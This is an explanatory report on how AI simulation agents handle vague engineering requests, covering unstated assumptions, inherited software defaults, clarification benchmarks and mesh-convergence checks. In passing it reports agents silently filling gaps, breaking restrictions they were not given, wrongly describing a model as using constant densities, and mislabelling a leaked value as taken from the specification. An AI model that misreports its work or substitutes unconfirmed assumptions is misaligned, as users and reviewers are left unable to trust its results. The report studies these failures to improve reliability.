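Before breakthrough, each litre of injected water pushes out a litre of oil, so the last column is also the fraction of the oil recovered before any water appears. All three rows fit the word "unfavourable", yet recovery in the first is about three times that in the third. If the agent confused the two terms and made water ten times as viscous as the oil, breakthrough would come at 0.98 pore volumes instead of 0.46. The solver would conserve mass and converge in every case.

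Two competent people could classify the first row differently even after looking up the definition. Engineers usually define "unfavourable" as a mobility ratio above 1, where mobility is relative permeability divided by viscosity. For oil twice as viscous as water, comparing pure water with pure oil gives a ratio of 2, which is unfavourable. Comparing the total mobility just behind the front with the mobility of the oil ahead gives 2(1 − S), or 0.85, which is favourable.

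### One bracket and three supports

In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave a group of agents a photograph of an L-shaped steel shelf bracket and no text. The agents had to infer the dimensions, the steel, the load and how the wall holds the bracket. They settled on a load of 200 newtons spread along the horizontal arm and tried three interpretations of the support.

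| Support | Peak stress | Largest deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at all three screw holes | 1,651 MPa | 10.77 mm |
| Whole back face fixed to the wall | 799 MPa | 6.59 mm |
| Top hole fixed, lower two free to slide vertically | 2,024 MPa | 11.15 mm |

Fixing the whole back face instead of the screw holes cuts the computed peak stress from 1,651 to 799 megapascals, but the size of this drop depends partly on the mesh. The peak is at the edge of the fixed region, where the model changes abruptly from held to free. In the exact solution of the elastic equations, the stress there is infinite (a singularity), so the computed value depends on the size of the mesh cells. With a coarser mesh, the peak for the screw-hole case dropped from 1,651 to 1,166 megapascals, while the deflection changed by only 2.7%. Comparing the two peaks therefore can't show how much the support affects the strength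 of a real bracket.

The stress at the bend, which the agents calculated by hand from the load and the dimensions, is a better basis for comparison. The load produces a bending moment of 12,500 newton-millimetres there, which causes a nominal stress of 480 megapascals in a bar 25 mm wide and 2.5 mm thick. This stress is the same for all three supports because the arm hangs free beyond the bend, but the deflection is 69% larger with the loosest support than with the stiffest. The bracket exceeds the agents' limits of 133 megapascals and 2.5 mm under every reading of the request.

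The position of the load mattered more than the support. Concentrating the 200 newtons at the tip of the arm doubled the bending stress to 960 megapascals and raised the deflection from 10.77 to 33.75 mm.

Wilke later measured the bracket. The arm was 150 mm long and the steel was 3.0 mm thick, but the agents had estimated 125 mm and 2.5 mm. They had given each dimension a band of plus or minus 15%, and five of the ten measured dimensions fell outside it. The simplest formula for deflection depends on the ratio of length to thickness, which is 50 with either set of numbers (author's calculation), so checking only the deflection with this formula would have missed both errors.

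The study also shows why "use conservative values" is ambiguous. Before the runs, an agent labelled the fully fixed back face as the conservative choice for strength, but that choice produced the lowest peak stress. Wilke argues that the conservative value depends on the type of loading and the kind of failure. Under a given force, a flexible structure deflects more, so a low stiffness is the conservative assumption. If something instead pushes the part through a given distance, a stiff structure develops larger forces, so a high stiffness is the conservative assumption.

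### Do agents notice the gap?

An engineer given an incomplete task asks the client or writes down an assumption. *MarkovSim* (2026), which describes an agent system for long simulation jobs, reports that an agent given an incomplete task starts building the model immediately and fills the gaps with unstated assumptions.

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models find such gaps when told to look for them. Experts created 1,142 flawed requests by removing details from well-defined problems in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and differential equations, or by inserting contradictions. Each model could ask one question per turn for up to 11 turns, then had to write out the full specification. Another language model played the user and answered only from the original problem.

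A request counted as resolved if the final specification was correct and kept the user's intent, and if the model had settled every planted flaw through the conversation. GPT-5.2, the best of five models, resolved 52.7% of requests with missing information. The best score was 29.8% in fluid mechanics and 72.1% in differential equations. Numerical settings and solver choices were among the details that models recovered least often, at rates of roughly 10 to 21%.

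Contradictions were easier to resolve, but a different model did best. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 82.7% of them, while GPT-5.2, which had been ahead on missing information, resolved only 56.0%. A model that is good at asking for missing information may therefore still accept contradictory statements.

The researchers also counted silent resolutions, where the model wrote a correct specification without ever raising the issue. Averaged over the models, these made up 8.2% of cases with missing information and 14.7% of those with contradictions. In the contradictory differential-equation problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct specification in 31.5% of cases, none of which it had settled through the conversation. Silent guesses that were wrong counted as ordinary failures, so these figures understate how often models guess.

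The scores are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the grading, and it agreed with human raters only 71% of the time on whether a case was resolved through conversation. The five models tested are also no longer the newest. On the other hand, they were instructed to look for missing and contradictory information, which most users wouldn't think to ask for.

More recent models, tested without a simulated user, also rarely asked for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20,160 times on 48 general computer tasks, such as setting file permissions and preparing reports. Each task had a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. The test combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with four harnesses, the programs that run the agent's loop and supply its tools. On the vague or incomplete versions, agents asked for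 clarification in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and 26.6% with the fourth. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model.

Whether anyone would notice an omission depended on what was missing. Without a stated goal, agents completed only 13.8% of runs, so the problem was visible as unfinished work. Without the stated restrictions, such as which files were off limits, they completed 77.5%, slightly more than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a restriction. The violations are little evidence of incompetence, since agents could hardly obey rules they hadn't been given, but they could not be detected from the completion rate. The beam request has both kinds of gap. The missing cross-section stops the solver, but the unspecified support does not.

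Huang and colleagues also estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks missing the goal, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks missing the restrictions, because agents seldom asked about restrictions.

Some simulation systems use "clarify" to mean filling in missing details without asking the user. *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation*, by Park, Moon and Ryu, describes MCP-SIM, in which an "Input Clarifier" infers the missing geometry, equations and boundary conditions and stores them as the official problem definition. Other agents write the code, run it and repair failures. On twelve tasks, eight of them deliberately incomplete, GPT-4 solved six in a single attempt. Adding the clarifier raised this to eight, and adding error diagnosis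 raised it to ten. The full system solved all twelve.

"Solved" meant that the simulation converged and the result looked physically plausible. The hardest request was to "simulate crack propagation in a square domain with a central circle", and it gave no sizes, material or load. MCP-SIM treated the circle as a hole, chose everything else, and after ten rounds of repair produced a crack pattern that resembled one in a published study. But the circle could equally be a disc of stiffer material, and cracks would develop differently around it.

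MCP-SIM's score of twelve out of twelve shows that it can find a workable problem behind a vague request, but the test did not measure whether it was the problem the user had in mind. That hardly matters for a student who wants to see what a crack simulation looks like, and MCP-SIM helps by logging its assumptions and explaining its boundary conditions in a report. But a plausible result is not enough for an engineer who has a particular plate in mind.

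### Labelling each value by its origin

Duangsano and colleagues make the translation visible with four labels for the origin of each value:

- **Stated**: the value appears word for word in the source.
- **Derived**: the agent calculated it from stated values, and shows the calculation.
- **Assumed**: the agent supplied a default, which the user has to confirm.
- **Missing**: there is no value yet, and the user has to provide one.

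Building may start only when nothing is Missing and the user has confirmed each Assumed value. Applied to the steel beam "held at both ends", the list would look like this:

| Entry in the input file | Basis in the request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Length 4 m | "4 metres long" | Stated |
| Total load 40 kN | 10 kN per metre × 4 m | Derived |
| Stiffness 210 GPa | "steel" | Assumed |
| No slope at either end | "held at both ends" | Assumed |
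| Cross-section | none | Missing |

The label has to describe the entry in the input file, since that is what the solver uses. The user wrote "held at both ends" but did not mention slope. The agent inferred the slope condition, so it would be careless to label the support as Stated just because the phrase appears in the request. The agent should show the user the condition in words that make the inference clear, such as "ends built in so that they cannot rotate".

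The procedure can still fail if a value is left off the list. When the tunnel agents overlooked the surface load, there was no entry to label Missing, and nothing in the later steps showed whether the load was an oversight or a deliberate zero. A fixed checklist for each type of problem reduces this risk. If the checklist includes "surface load", the agent has to enter a value or label it Missing.

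Agents can also apply the wrong label. In an early round of the tunnel study, project notes leaked into the agents' working context, and a weaker model took a value from them but labelled it as read from the specification. The researchers discarded all the affected runs. If agents had to quote the exact words behind every Stated value and give their location, ordinary code could catch many such errors by searching the source for the quote.

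The tunnel study doesn't show how much the labels help. The researchers switched off the confirmation step so that every run would be unaided, and the system used defaults for values labeled Assumed. They also dropped a planned comparison with a version that bypassed this stage.

### Asking, assuming and running the alternatives

Confirming every assumption takes time, and a user faced with ten questions may start approving defaults without reading them. The user may also be unable to answer some questions. Someone who wants a shelf bracket probably knows what the wall is made of, but not which solver tolerance to use. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software tasks, therefore considers separately how much a missing detail matters and whether the user can supply it.

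MarkovSim's first agent works through the text, drawings and data with the engineer before planning starts, but leaves details such as material parameters until it is clear they are needed. This keeps the first conversation short, but it works only if the later stages stop and ask, so the agent needs a way to reach the user throughout the job. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, gives agents a tool for asking the user and a notice that critical information may be missing, but the agents still decide whether to use the tool.

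To choose its questions, the agent can rank the unspecified values by how much they affect the quantity of interest. For the beam, lowering the stiffness of steel from 210 to 190 gigapascals increases the sag by 11%, while changing the supports from clamped to simple increases it fivefold, and only the change of supports takes the sag past the limit. The agent should therefore ask about the supports and can record the stiffness as an assumption.

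In the bracket study, an agent used its runs and calculations to make this kind of ranking. It put steel thickness and load position first, followed by the support. The steel's stiffness came fifth, because lowering it to 190 gigapascals increased the deflection by only 5.3% and left the stress unchanged. Measuring the bracket and asking what will stand on the shelf would therefore have been more useful than finding a more accurate stiffness value.

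If the user can't answer or isn't available, the agent can run each plausible reading and report the range of results. Agents make this kind of sensitivity study cheaper than it used to be. The whole bracket job, with seven runs of the original design and three of a thicker one, took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar in model fees. The approach is less attractive for the tunnels, where one solution takes hours.

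The number of runs also grows quickly, since four open values with three readings each make 81 combinations. Varying one value at a time takes only nine runs but can miss the worst case. Wilke's agents combined the tip load only with the support at all three screw holes, never with the looser support that gave the largest deflection under the spread load. The 33.75 mm they reported as the worst case may therefore be too low, even among the readings they considered.

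A sensitivity study also covers only the readings that someone thought of. The bracket study assumes for all three supports that the screws stay in the wall. Wilke notes that screws pulling out of plasterboard would need a different model, which the agents did not run.

If every reading leads to the same decision, as it did for the bracket, the agent can report the range of results and the assumption behind it. If some readings meet the limit and others don't, a person has to choose, and the agent can use the results to explain the choice. For example, it can ask whether the ends of the beam are built into the wall or just rest on it, and add that only built-in ends keep the sag within the limit. This is more useful than asking whether the ends are "clamped" or "simply supported", which means little to someone who doesn't know the terms.

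## Finding the defaults that nobody chose

An agent can label a value as Assumed only if it knows it is assuming something. A solver needs many more values than most input files set, and the software supplies the rest as inherited defaults. The agent doesn't choose these defaults, so it has nothing to enter in its assumption log, which lists the choices it made where the request didn't specify what to do.

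An inherited default is harder to catch than a bad assumption. If an agent assumes that oil is fifty times as viscous as water, the number appears in the code and in the log, and a reviewer who knows the field can object. But if the software supplies a default for how much the oil shrinks under pressure, the value appears in neither place, and the reviewer has to know what the software fills in to notice the omission. Lie and colleagues ran into such a case while testing JutulGPT, their agent for the reservoir simulator JutulDarcy.

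### Rebuilding a reservoir from its description

They started with a model that a researcher and an agent built together. The request described a block of rock 1,000 by 1,000 by 50 metres, divided into 300,000 cells and bent into a dome. Four wells in the corners inject water, and three inside the block produce oil. The rock has three layers, each with random permeabilities around a stated mean. Together, the injectors deliver one pore volume of water over ten years. The request deliberately left many details open and ended with "Consult me for important decisions, and explicitly state all assumptions."

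The agent, running on GPT-5.2, dealt carefully with the gaps it recognised. It asked about the porosity, viscosities, densities, relative permeabilities, starting conditions, wells and height of the dome, and proposed a value for each, with a reason. The researcher replaced the constant porosity it proposed with a random one. The agent then calculated the pore volume of the bent block, derived the injection rates from it, and repaired its script several times until the simulation ran for the full ten years.

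Next, the agent wrote three descriptions of the finished model. The "reproduction prompt" listed formulas and settings and was meant to allow the model to be recreated exactly. The technical report gave the equations without referring to any particular software. The third was a paragraph in the style of a journal article. Lie and colleagues gave each text to a fresh agent that had no access to the original code and could not ask questions. All three agents built models that ran to completion and produced plausible flow, but none matched the original.

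| Compared with the original | From the reproduction prompt | From the technical report | From the journal-style summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rock properties | different | different | different |
| Fluid densities | vary with pressure, as in the original | constant | constant |
| Positions of the producing wells | same | same | different |
| Dome shape and pore volume | same | same | different |

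The rock differed even though the reproduction prompt specified the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not how the program uses them. The original script drew all the permeabilities for a layer and then its porosities, while the new one drew both values cell by cell. Both scripts followed the specified statistics, but they gave the same cell different rock properties. Lie and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the large-scale flow here, because neighbouring cells were independent and the differences tend to average out. If the permeable rock formed connected channels, a different draw could link an injection well to a different production well.

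The densities differed because the original agent never set the compressibility of the fluids. JutulDarcy therefore used its default, in which density rises with pressure, and this default appeared in neither the log nor the technical report. The agent that worked from the report noticed the omission and set both compressibilities to zero. This choice was easy to find and reverse because it took only two lines of code.

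In a simpler waterflood from the same study, JutulGPT had written a compressibility of 10⁻¹⁰ per pascal for both fluids into the script, so a lack of information about the parameter does not explain the original omission.

The agent that wrote the journal-style summary wrongly stated that the model used "constant densities". It probably described the two density values it had entered without checking which law the simulator applied to them. The agent that rebuilt the model therefore had good reason to make the fluids incompressible.

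That agent also placed the three producers symmetrically, because the summary did not give their coordinates. The producers operate at a fixed pressure, so moving them changes how much each one produces.

The summary gave the dome's height as 30 metres but not its shape, and the agent chose a different formula from the original. In the original, the top of the block follows a bell curve while the bottom stays flat, so the dome thickens the block from 50 metres to an average of about 69. A sine-shaped dome of the same height would give an average of 62 metres and about 10% less pore volume (author's calculation; Lie and colleagues do not give the size of the change in their rebuilt model). Since the request was to inject one pore volume, the injected water volume would fall by the same proportion, and both models would still satisfy the instruction exactly.

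Lie and colleagues note that the model built from the reproduction prompt used compressible fluids, as the original did. It probably inherited the same default. Having a fresh agent rebuild a model from its description can therefore expose a hidden default, but only if the new agent makes a different choice. The experiment used one agent per text, so it shows that such differences occur but not how often.

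### Why compressibility changed the flow

According to SINTEF's *Secondary variables (properties)*, part of the JutulDarcy manual, the density law is

ρ = ρ_ref exp(c(p − p_ref))

Here p is the pressure, c the compressibility, and ρ_ref the density at a reference pressure p_ref. The model's densities of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre for water and 800 for oil were surface values, where the pressure is 1 bar, but the reservoir was at 88 to 90 bar.

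Water sinks through oil because it is denser, at a speed proportional to the difference in density. In the incompressible model, that difference stayed at 200 kilograms per cubic metre, and the water quickly sank to the bottom layer, which was also the most permeable. It then flowed along that layer beneath the oil, with a sharp upper edge.

In the original model, pressure made the oil denser and brought its density closer to the water's, so the water sank more slowly. Compressible fluids also absorb part of any pressure change by shrinking or expanding, so pressure spreads gradually through the rock. Lie and colleagues explain that this slowed the vertical movement further. The water instead pushed through the oil in irregular fingers and left a patchy mixture.

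The size of the effect suggests that the inherited compressibility was unusually high. An ordinary crude oil has a compressibility of around 10⁻⁴ per bar, which would raise its density from 800 to only 807 at reservoir pressure. Even if the water did not compress, halving the density difference between oil and water would take an oil compressibility of about 1.3 × 10⁻³ per bar, roughly ten times the ordinary value (author's calculation). If the explanation is right, an engineer who had seen the number would probably have questioned it.

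### Eighteen teams and one specification

Human teams also leave important choices unrecorded. *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025) compared how research groups and companies simulated the same underground store of carbon dioxide. The project, SPE11, was the eleventh in a series run by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Three of the four people behind JutulGPT took part.

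The organisers tried hard to leave nothing unspecified. They defined the geometry, rock, fluid laws, wells and injection schedule, and had four likely participants test the draft. They also provided scripts and sample input files, and held two trial submissions with workshops. Of the 45 groups that signed up, 18 delivered valid results.

To compare the results, Nordbotten and colleagues combined differences in pressure, temperature and carbon dioxide location into a single distance. A distance of 1 means two results are typically far apart on every measure. The table covers a two-dimensional slice of the reservoir, the only version that all 18 groups simulated.

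| Results compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| All 34 results | 1.31 on average |
| 16 results from similar methods on the same grid | 0.89 on average |
| The same team's results with moderately smaller cells | 0.50 on average |
| The same team using two simulators | 0.62 and 0.91 |
| Different teams using the same simulator | 0.62 to 1.20 |

The 16 similar results differed from each other by more than a team's own results changed when it moderately refined its grid, even though they should have been close together. Participants' answers to questionnaires about their methods did not explain most of the variation. Nordbotten and colleagues conclude that unreported human choices mattered at least as much as the reported computational ones.

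The researchers reached this conclusion partly by assuming that people caused the spread among similar simulations, since teams could in theory control numerical errors through their solver settings. Some of the spread may still be numerical. The table also contains too few pairs of teams and simulators to separate the effect of the team from that of the simulator.

Some of the unreported differences were mistakes. One team placed a well 100 metres too high in all its three-dimensional models, and another wrongly held the pressure constant at the top boundary. Other differences arose because many participants could only choose from the thermodynamic relations built into their software, even though the organisers had specified a common set. In one of SINTEF's results, the rock near a well cooled to −50 °C, while several other teams reported a minimum of 10 °C. This appears to be due to a different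 way of calculating the heat content of the injected carbon dioxide. SPE11 therefore supports the broader point about undocumented choices, but doesn't measure how much of the variation came from defaults.

The teams also had more chances to find errors than most simulation projects allow. After the submission deadline, participants or organisers updated or corrected about 80% of the data that the study kept. A hidden choice can change some results a great deal and barely affect others. Even after the corrections, several quantities commonly differed by a factor of two to three, but all the groups that simulated the full three-dimensional reservoir agreed that at most 1% of the injected carbon dioxide would enter the sealing rock.

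### Tutorials as a source of defaults

An agent also inherits values when it starts from a worked example, and someone chose those values for a different problem. A reviewer can read them all in the input file but can't tell by looking which ones the agent copied and which it chose deliberately.

Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested general coding agents on engineering simulations. They used FoamBench's field comparison to measure success on its 110 basic cases. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 80.9% without access to tutorials, 92.7% when it could open them, and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one first.

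They prompt the agent to copy the closest tutorial and keep every value that the request doesn't name, including the mesh, the reference pressure and the turbulence model's constants, even if these seem inconsistent with the request. Before writing any file, the agent must also compare the request with the tutorial and state where its setup will differ from the tutorial.

The benchmark favours this rule because its basic cases are variations on the same tutorials. When a request omits a value, the tutorial's value is therefore likely to match the reference solution. The prompt even includes a warning that changing the mesh without being asked would make the case fail the evaluation. Shi and Zhang did not test the rule separately from access to the tutorials, and they ran each configuration only once, so the rule's own contribution is unknown.

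Keeping the tutorial's values protects the user when the request is a small variation on it. The settings in a working example fit together, and an agent that changes one because it looks odd can break the others. Suppose a request gives both the speed and the pressure of the air at an inlet, while the tutorial fixes the speed at the inlet and the pressure at the outlet. If the agent also fixes the inlet pressure, it imposes one condition too many and the solver may not converge. The prompt includes this case as the reason the agent should normally follow the tutorial.

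The rule becomes risky when the request changes the conditions the tutorial's values depend on. Suppose a tutorial simulates air circulating in a room at 300 kelvin, and someone asks for the same flow in an oven at 500 kelvin. A common simplified model makes the upward force on warm air proportional to its thermal expansion coefficient, which for a gas is 1 divided by the absolute temperature. The user gives the oven's temperature but not the coefficient, so the agent keeps 1/300 instead of 1/500. The force is then 67% too strong (author's example), but the run can still converge.

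The prompt can also lead an agent to override the user's words. One FoamBench tutorial simulates shallow water over a bump and sets a different depth there. If a user asks for "uniform" starting conditions, the agent must apply "uniform" only to the background and keep the different depth at the bump. This is a sensible guess for a benchmark built from the tutorial, but a user who wants uniform conditions everywhere would get a simulation of the wrong problem. Shi and Zhang list "over-trusting the tutorial" among the ways their agents fail.

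Under their checklist, the agent states what it changed, but for an engineering job it is more useful for the agent to list what it kept, starting with values that depend on size, speed, temperature or pressure. Solver syntax and file structure are much safer to reuse across problems.

### Required arguments and rejected names

The easiest way to deal with a dangerous default is to remove it. In the Bangkok tunnel study, the tool that creates a new model originally used a ground area of 10 by 10 metres if the agent gave no dimensions. Duangsano and colleagues found that this produced models that looked correct but were meaningless, and some of them ended up in the saved collection. For a tunnel 20 metres deep, with a typical k of 0.5, the edge of such a model would be only 5 metres from the centre line, where the settlement is still 88% of its maximum (author's calculation), so most of the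 trough would fall outside the model.

The researchers removed the default, so the tool now creates a model only if the agent supplies all four limits of the area. The agent can still supply bad limits, but they appear in its instruction, where a person or a program can check them. This approach suits the few values that define the problem, such as its size, materials, loads and supports. If a tool required every solver setting as well, an agent would probably fill in most of them by habit, and the important values would be harder to find.

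A tool should also reject argument names it does not recognise. Suppose an agent specifies a "width" of 100 metres, but the tool expects the limits under other names. A tool without this check ignores the width and uses its default. The agent's log then contains a value that never reached the solver, which is more misleading than no entry. Duangsano and colleagues made their tools stop with an error in such cases. This check catches invented arguments, but a tool still needs required arguments to catch omissions.

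In JutulGPT's simpler waterflood, the agent tried to set the density law using argument names that JutulDarcy did not accept. The run stopped and the agent corrected the line, so the finished script set the compressibility explicitly. The script for the 300,000-cell model had no line setting the compressibility, so no such error could stop the run.

Neither safeguard covers every way an agent can control a solver. One of the tunnel tools passes raw commands to PLAXIS, because the other 18 do not cover everything the program can do. An agent that uses this tool can still trigger PLAXIS's own defaults.

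### Listing the defaults in force

To expose the remaining defaults before the run, the software should fill in every missing value and then export the full configuration. Ordinary code can compare this export with the input file. Any setting that appears only in the export is an inherited default.

JutulDarcy already does part of this. SINTEF's *Your first JutulDarcy.jl simulation*, an introductory example from the manual, sets up a model without specifying a density law. Printing the model shows that the program has selected one with constant compressibility, along with a law for relative permeability. This printout would have alerted a reviewer to the hidden choice in the reservoir experiment, but it gives only the law's name, not the compressibility. A useful export has to include the numbers and their units.

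The same example shows why the list of defaults needs sorting. The script specifies permeability and porosity, and the program adds five other properties: rock density, and the heat capacity and thermal conductivity of both rock and fluid. These thermal values don't affect a waterflood at constant temperature, but they matter in a geothermal model. They also matter if someone injects cold carbon dioxide, because the fluid's default heat capacity is roughly that of water. SINTEF warns in the manual that such values "can severely impact your simulation results" and tells users to check them.

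The list should begin with physical values that the current equations use. Numerical settings can come next, and values the run does not use can go last. For a case copied from a tutorial, the list should also include values that match the tutorial but do not appear in the request, because a comparison with the input file alone would not reveal them.

Lie and colleagues propose that the agent keep a checklist of the choices each configuration leaves to defaults, and either log each one or ask the user to confirm it. They also want simulators to record their defaults in a form agents can read. The simulator's record is more dependable, because an agent can omit from its checklist the same default it overlooked while writing the code. Lie and colleagues expect better agents to make fewer explicit mistakes, but not necessarily fewer of these tacit ones.

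The list should also show which checks were skipped. When the verification agent in the tunnel study lacks the information for an optional check, it skips the check and says so in its verdict. Without that note, a reader could take a clean result to mean that the agent had checked everything.

### Varying the defaults that could matter

A list of the values the software chose doesn't show which of them affect the answer. Repeat runs can rank them by their effect, as they did for the open values in the bracket study. In the reservoir experiment, one extra run with zero compressibility would have revealed the change in flow. Someone would still have had to compare the two results, since JutulGPT did not yet compare outputs itself.

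The waterflood from the previous section shows how much a harmless-looking default can matter. There, the relative permeabilities were quadratic, so water breaks through after 0.46 pore volumes when the oil is ten times as viscous. JutulDarcy's function for this kind of law uses an exponent of 1 if the script does not give one, as SINTEF documents. The water's share of the flow then becomes

f(S) = S / (S + m(1 − S))

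where S is the water saturation and m the viscosity of water divided by that of oil, as before. For m below 1, the slope of this curve is steepest at S = 0, where it equals 1/m. The leading edge of the water therefore reaches the outlet after m pore volumes, or 0.1 instead of 0.46 (author's calculation). An agent that left out the exponent would predict breakthrough more than four times too early.

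When there are too many defaults to rerun the simulation for each one, Jutul, the framework beneath JutulDarcy, can help by calculating how a result responds to small changes in almost any parameter, including the grid spacing and the time step. Multiplying each response by the parameter's plausible range gives a rough ranking, and full runs can then test the most influential defaults. Lie and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a future use of their agent but have not tested it.

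The ranking is least reliable for large changes. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.01 reveals little about the effect of doubling it, and measuring the effect of a different physical law usually requires a new run.

Some hidden choices are not parameters. The order in which a script draws random numbers, for example, does not appear in any list of settings, and the model's output cannot be differentiated with respect to it. Running the model with several seeds shows whether a different draw would change the answer. Anyone reproducing a particular reservoir needs the generated permeabilities and porosities, or the exact code and software versions that produced them.

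## Setting the mesh, time step and tolerances

An agent can inherit a cell size or time step as easily as a compressibility, but these numerical settings are easier to test. The agent can rerun the case with finer settings without knowing more about the physical problem, as long as someone has decided how accurate the answer needs to be.

### Why one mesh is not enough

Discretisation error arises because a solver stores only a few numbers for each cell and estimates from them how quantities change from point to point, so it misses some of the variation inside each cell.

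The residual can't reveal this error, because it measures only how well the current numbers satisfy the cell-by-cell equations. Suppose an agent computes the drag coefficient of a car's wing mirror on three meshes, halving the cell size each time, and gets 1.30, 1.12 and 1.06. The residual can fall to almost zero in all three runs. Someone who saw only the first run would have a fully converged solution with a drag about 26% too high, as the calculation below shows.

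The Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* rules out papers that rely on a single mesh. "Reasonable agreement" with an experiment is not a sufficient justification, especially if the model has adjustable constants, since these can compensate for numerical error.

### The loss of Sleipner A

In August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger. *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Selby, Vecchio and Collins, 1997) reports that it failed suddenly as crews lowered it in the water to receive its deck. The base had 24 hollow cells, each 12 metres across. Where the cells met, they enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells, whose walls had to withstand the pressure of the surrounding water.

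The designers had calculated the forces in these walls with a finite-element model. According to an extract from a SINTEF report, the failure came from an inaccurate approximation in that model, which underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, so the true stresses were almost 1.9 times the computed ones (author's calculation). The report puts the total loss at about 700 million dollars.

Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall had no stirrups where it broke, because the computed load seemed too small to need them. Stirrups are steel bars that tie a concrete wall together against shear. Either extending them higher up the wall or making another set of bars half a metre longer would have let the tricell withstand about 20 metres more water, so the reinforcement layout also contributed to the loss.

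*The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Industriminne Draugen, 2018) reports that the builder's own investigation reached the same main conclusion and that full-scale tests of eight wall sections confirmed it. *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, gives readers a basic mesh of a tricell to refine in order to improve the solution.

### The grid convergence index

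Once the cells are small enough, the discretisation error usually shrinks as a power of the cell size h:

f(h) ≈ f₀ + Chᵖ

f(h) is the computed quantity of interest, f₀ the value it would approach as the cell size h goes to zero, C a constant and p the order of convergence. With p = 2, halving the cell size cuts the error to a quarter. Because f₀, C and p are all unknown, finding them takes solutions on three meshes. Patrick Roache's grid convergence index (GCI) uses these values to put an error band on the finest-mesh solution. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* gives the steps, which are applied to the mirror below.

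1. Run the case on three meshes whose cell sizes differ by a constant ratio r. Here r = 2, and the results from finest to coarsest are f₁ = 1.06, f₂ = 1.12 and f₃ = 1.30.
2. Compute the observed order, p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)]/ln r. The differences are 0.18 and 0.06, so p = ln 3/ln 2 = 1.58.
3. Extrapolate to infinitely small cells with f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1). Since rᵖ = 3, this gives 1.06 − 0.06/2 = 1.03.
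4. Compute the index, GCI = F × |(f₁ − f₂)/f₁|/(rᵖ − 1), where F is a safety factor. With F = 1.25, the index is 1.25 × 0.0566/2, or about 3.5%.

| Mesh | Relative cell size | Drag coefficient | Above the extrapolated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 | 1.30 | 26% |
| Middle | 2 | 1.12 | 9% |
| Fine | 1 | 1.06 | 3% |

The safety factor of 1.25 applies to studies with three or more meshes. Two meshes are too few to compute the order of convergence, so the recommended factor rises to 3.

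An agent that stopped at the middle mesh would report a drag coefficient about 9% too high. If the design allowed a coefficient of up to 1.10, the agent would reject a mirror that meets the limit. The middle and fine mesh results differ by 5.7%, which understates the middle mesh's error because the fine mesh result is still 3% too high.

The NPARC Alliance adds a check that the meshes are in the asymptotic range, meaning fine enough for the power law to hold. It divides the index for the two coarser meshes by rᵖ times the index for the two finer ones, and the result should be close to 1. But if p comes from the same three meshes, this ratio always reduces to f₁/f₂ (author's derivation). In the NPARC example, an engine inlet, it equals 1.002 because the two finest results are almost the same. Comparing the observed order with the solver's theoretical order is more informative (1.79 and 2 for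 the inlet), and a fourth mesh gives an independent test.

### When the index fails

The index means little if the results don't follow a power law. Phillips and Roy (2014) note that this kind of extrapolation is accurate only in the asymptotic range, and a mesh too coarse to capture an eddy at all is outside that range.

Sometimes the results go up and then down as the cells shrink. The journal's formula still returns an order in these cases because it takes the absolute value of the ratio of differences, so code that computes the index has to check the signs of the differences separately. The Turbulence Modeling Resource, a reference website for flow models, gives no index in these cases or when the observed order is zero or negative. A difference close to zero is also suspicious, because two meshes can agree by coincidence.

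Such behaviour is common at individual points, even in simple flows. In a Journal of Fluids Engineering example of turbulent flow over a backward-facing step, the observed order at 22 points along one line ranges from 0.012 to 8.47. The velocity oscillates as the mesh is refined at a fifth of those points, and at 80% of the points in a laminar version. A total such as drag often behaves better, because local errors partly average out. Shock waves also make the formula fail locally, for a similar reason, but the NPARC Alliance still considers it usable for totals over the whole flow.

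Some quantities don't converge to a finite value as the mesh is refined, such as the peak stress at the edge of the bracket's support in Wilke's study. An agent that kept refining until that stress settled would never finish. It should measure the stress somewhere else or model the edge more realistically.

The meshes also have to be comparable. The journal recommends a ratio above 1.3 between cell sizes from one mesh to the next, and the same pattern of refinement throughout. If the agent regenerates each mesh with different settings near the wall, part of the change in drag comes from the new layout.

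Finally, the index covers only discretisation error. A beam model with the wrong supports can have an index of zero, and so can a flow simulation with the wrong turbulence model.

### Time steps and solver tolerances

The same procedure works for time steps. Suppose a hot part cools towards room temperature, and its excess temperature should fall to 36.8% of the starting value after one hour. A common and very stable method divides the excess by 1 + Δt at each step, where Δt is the step length in hours. After one hour, the calculated excess is 41.0% of the starting value with four steps, 39.0% with eight and 37.9% with sixteen. The four-step result is 11% too high even though the arithmetic is exact at every step.

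The three results give an observed order of 0.90, close to the theoretical 1, and an index of 4.1% for the finest result. The true error of that result is 3.0%, which falls within the 4.1% band (author's example). If a simulation has both cells and time steps, the NPARC Alliance allows the analyst to calculate a separate index for each and add the two.

Halving the cell size in a three-dimensional mesh gives eight times as many cells, and if the time step must also be halved, the computation grows about sixteenfold.

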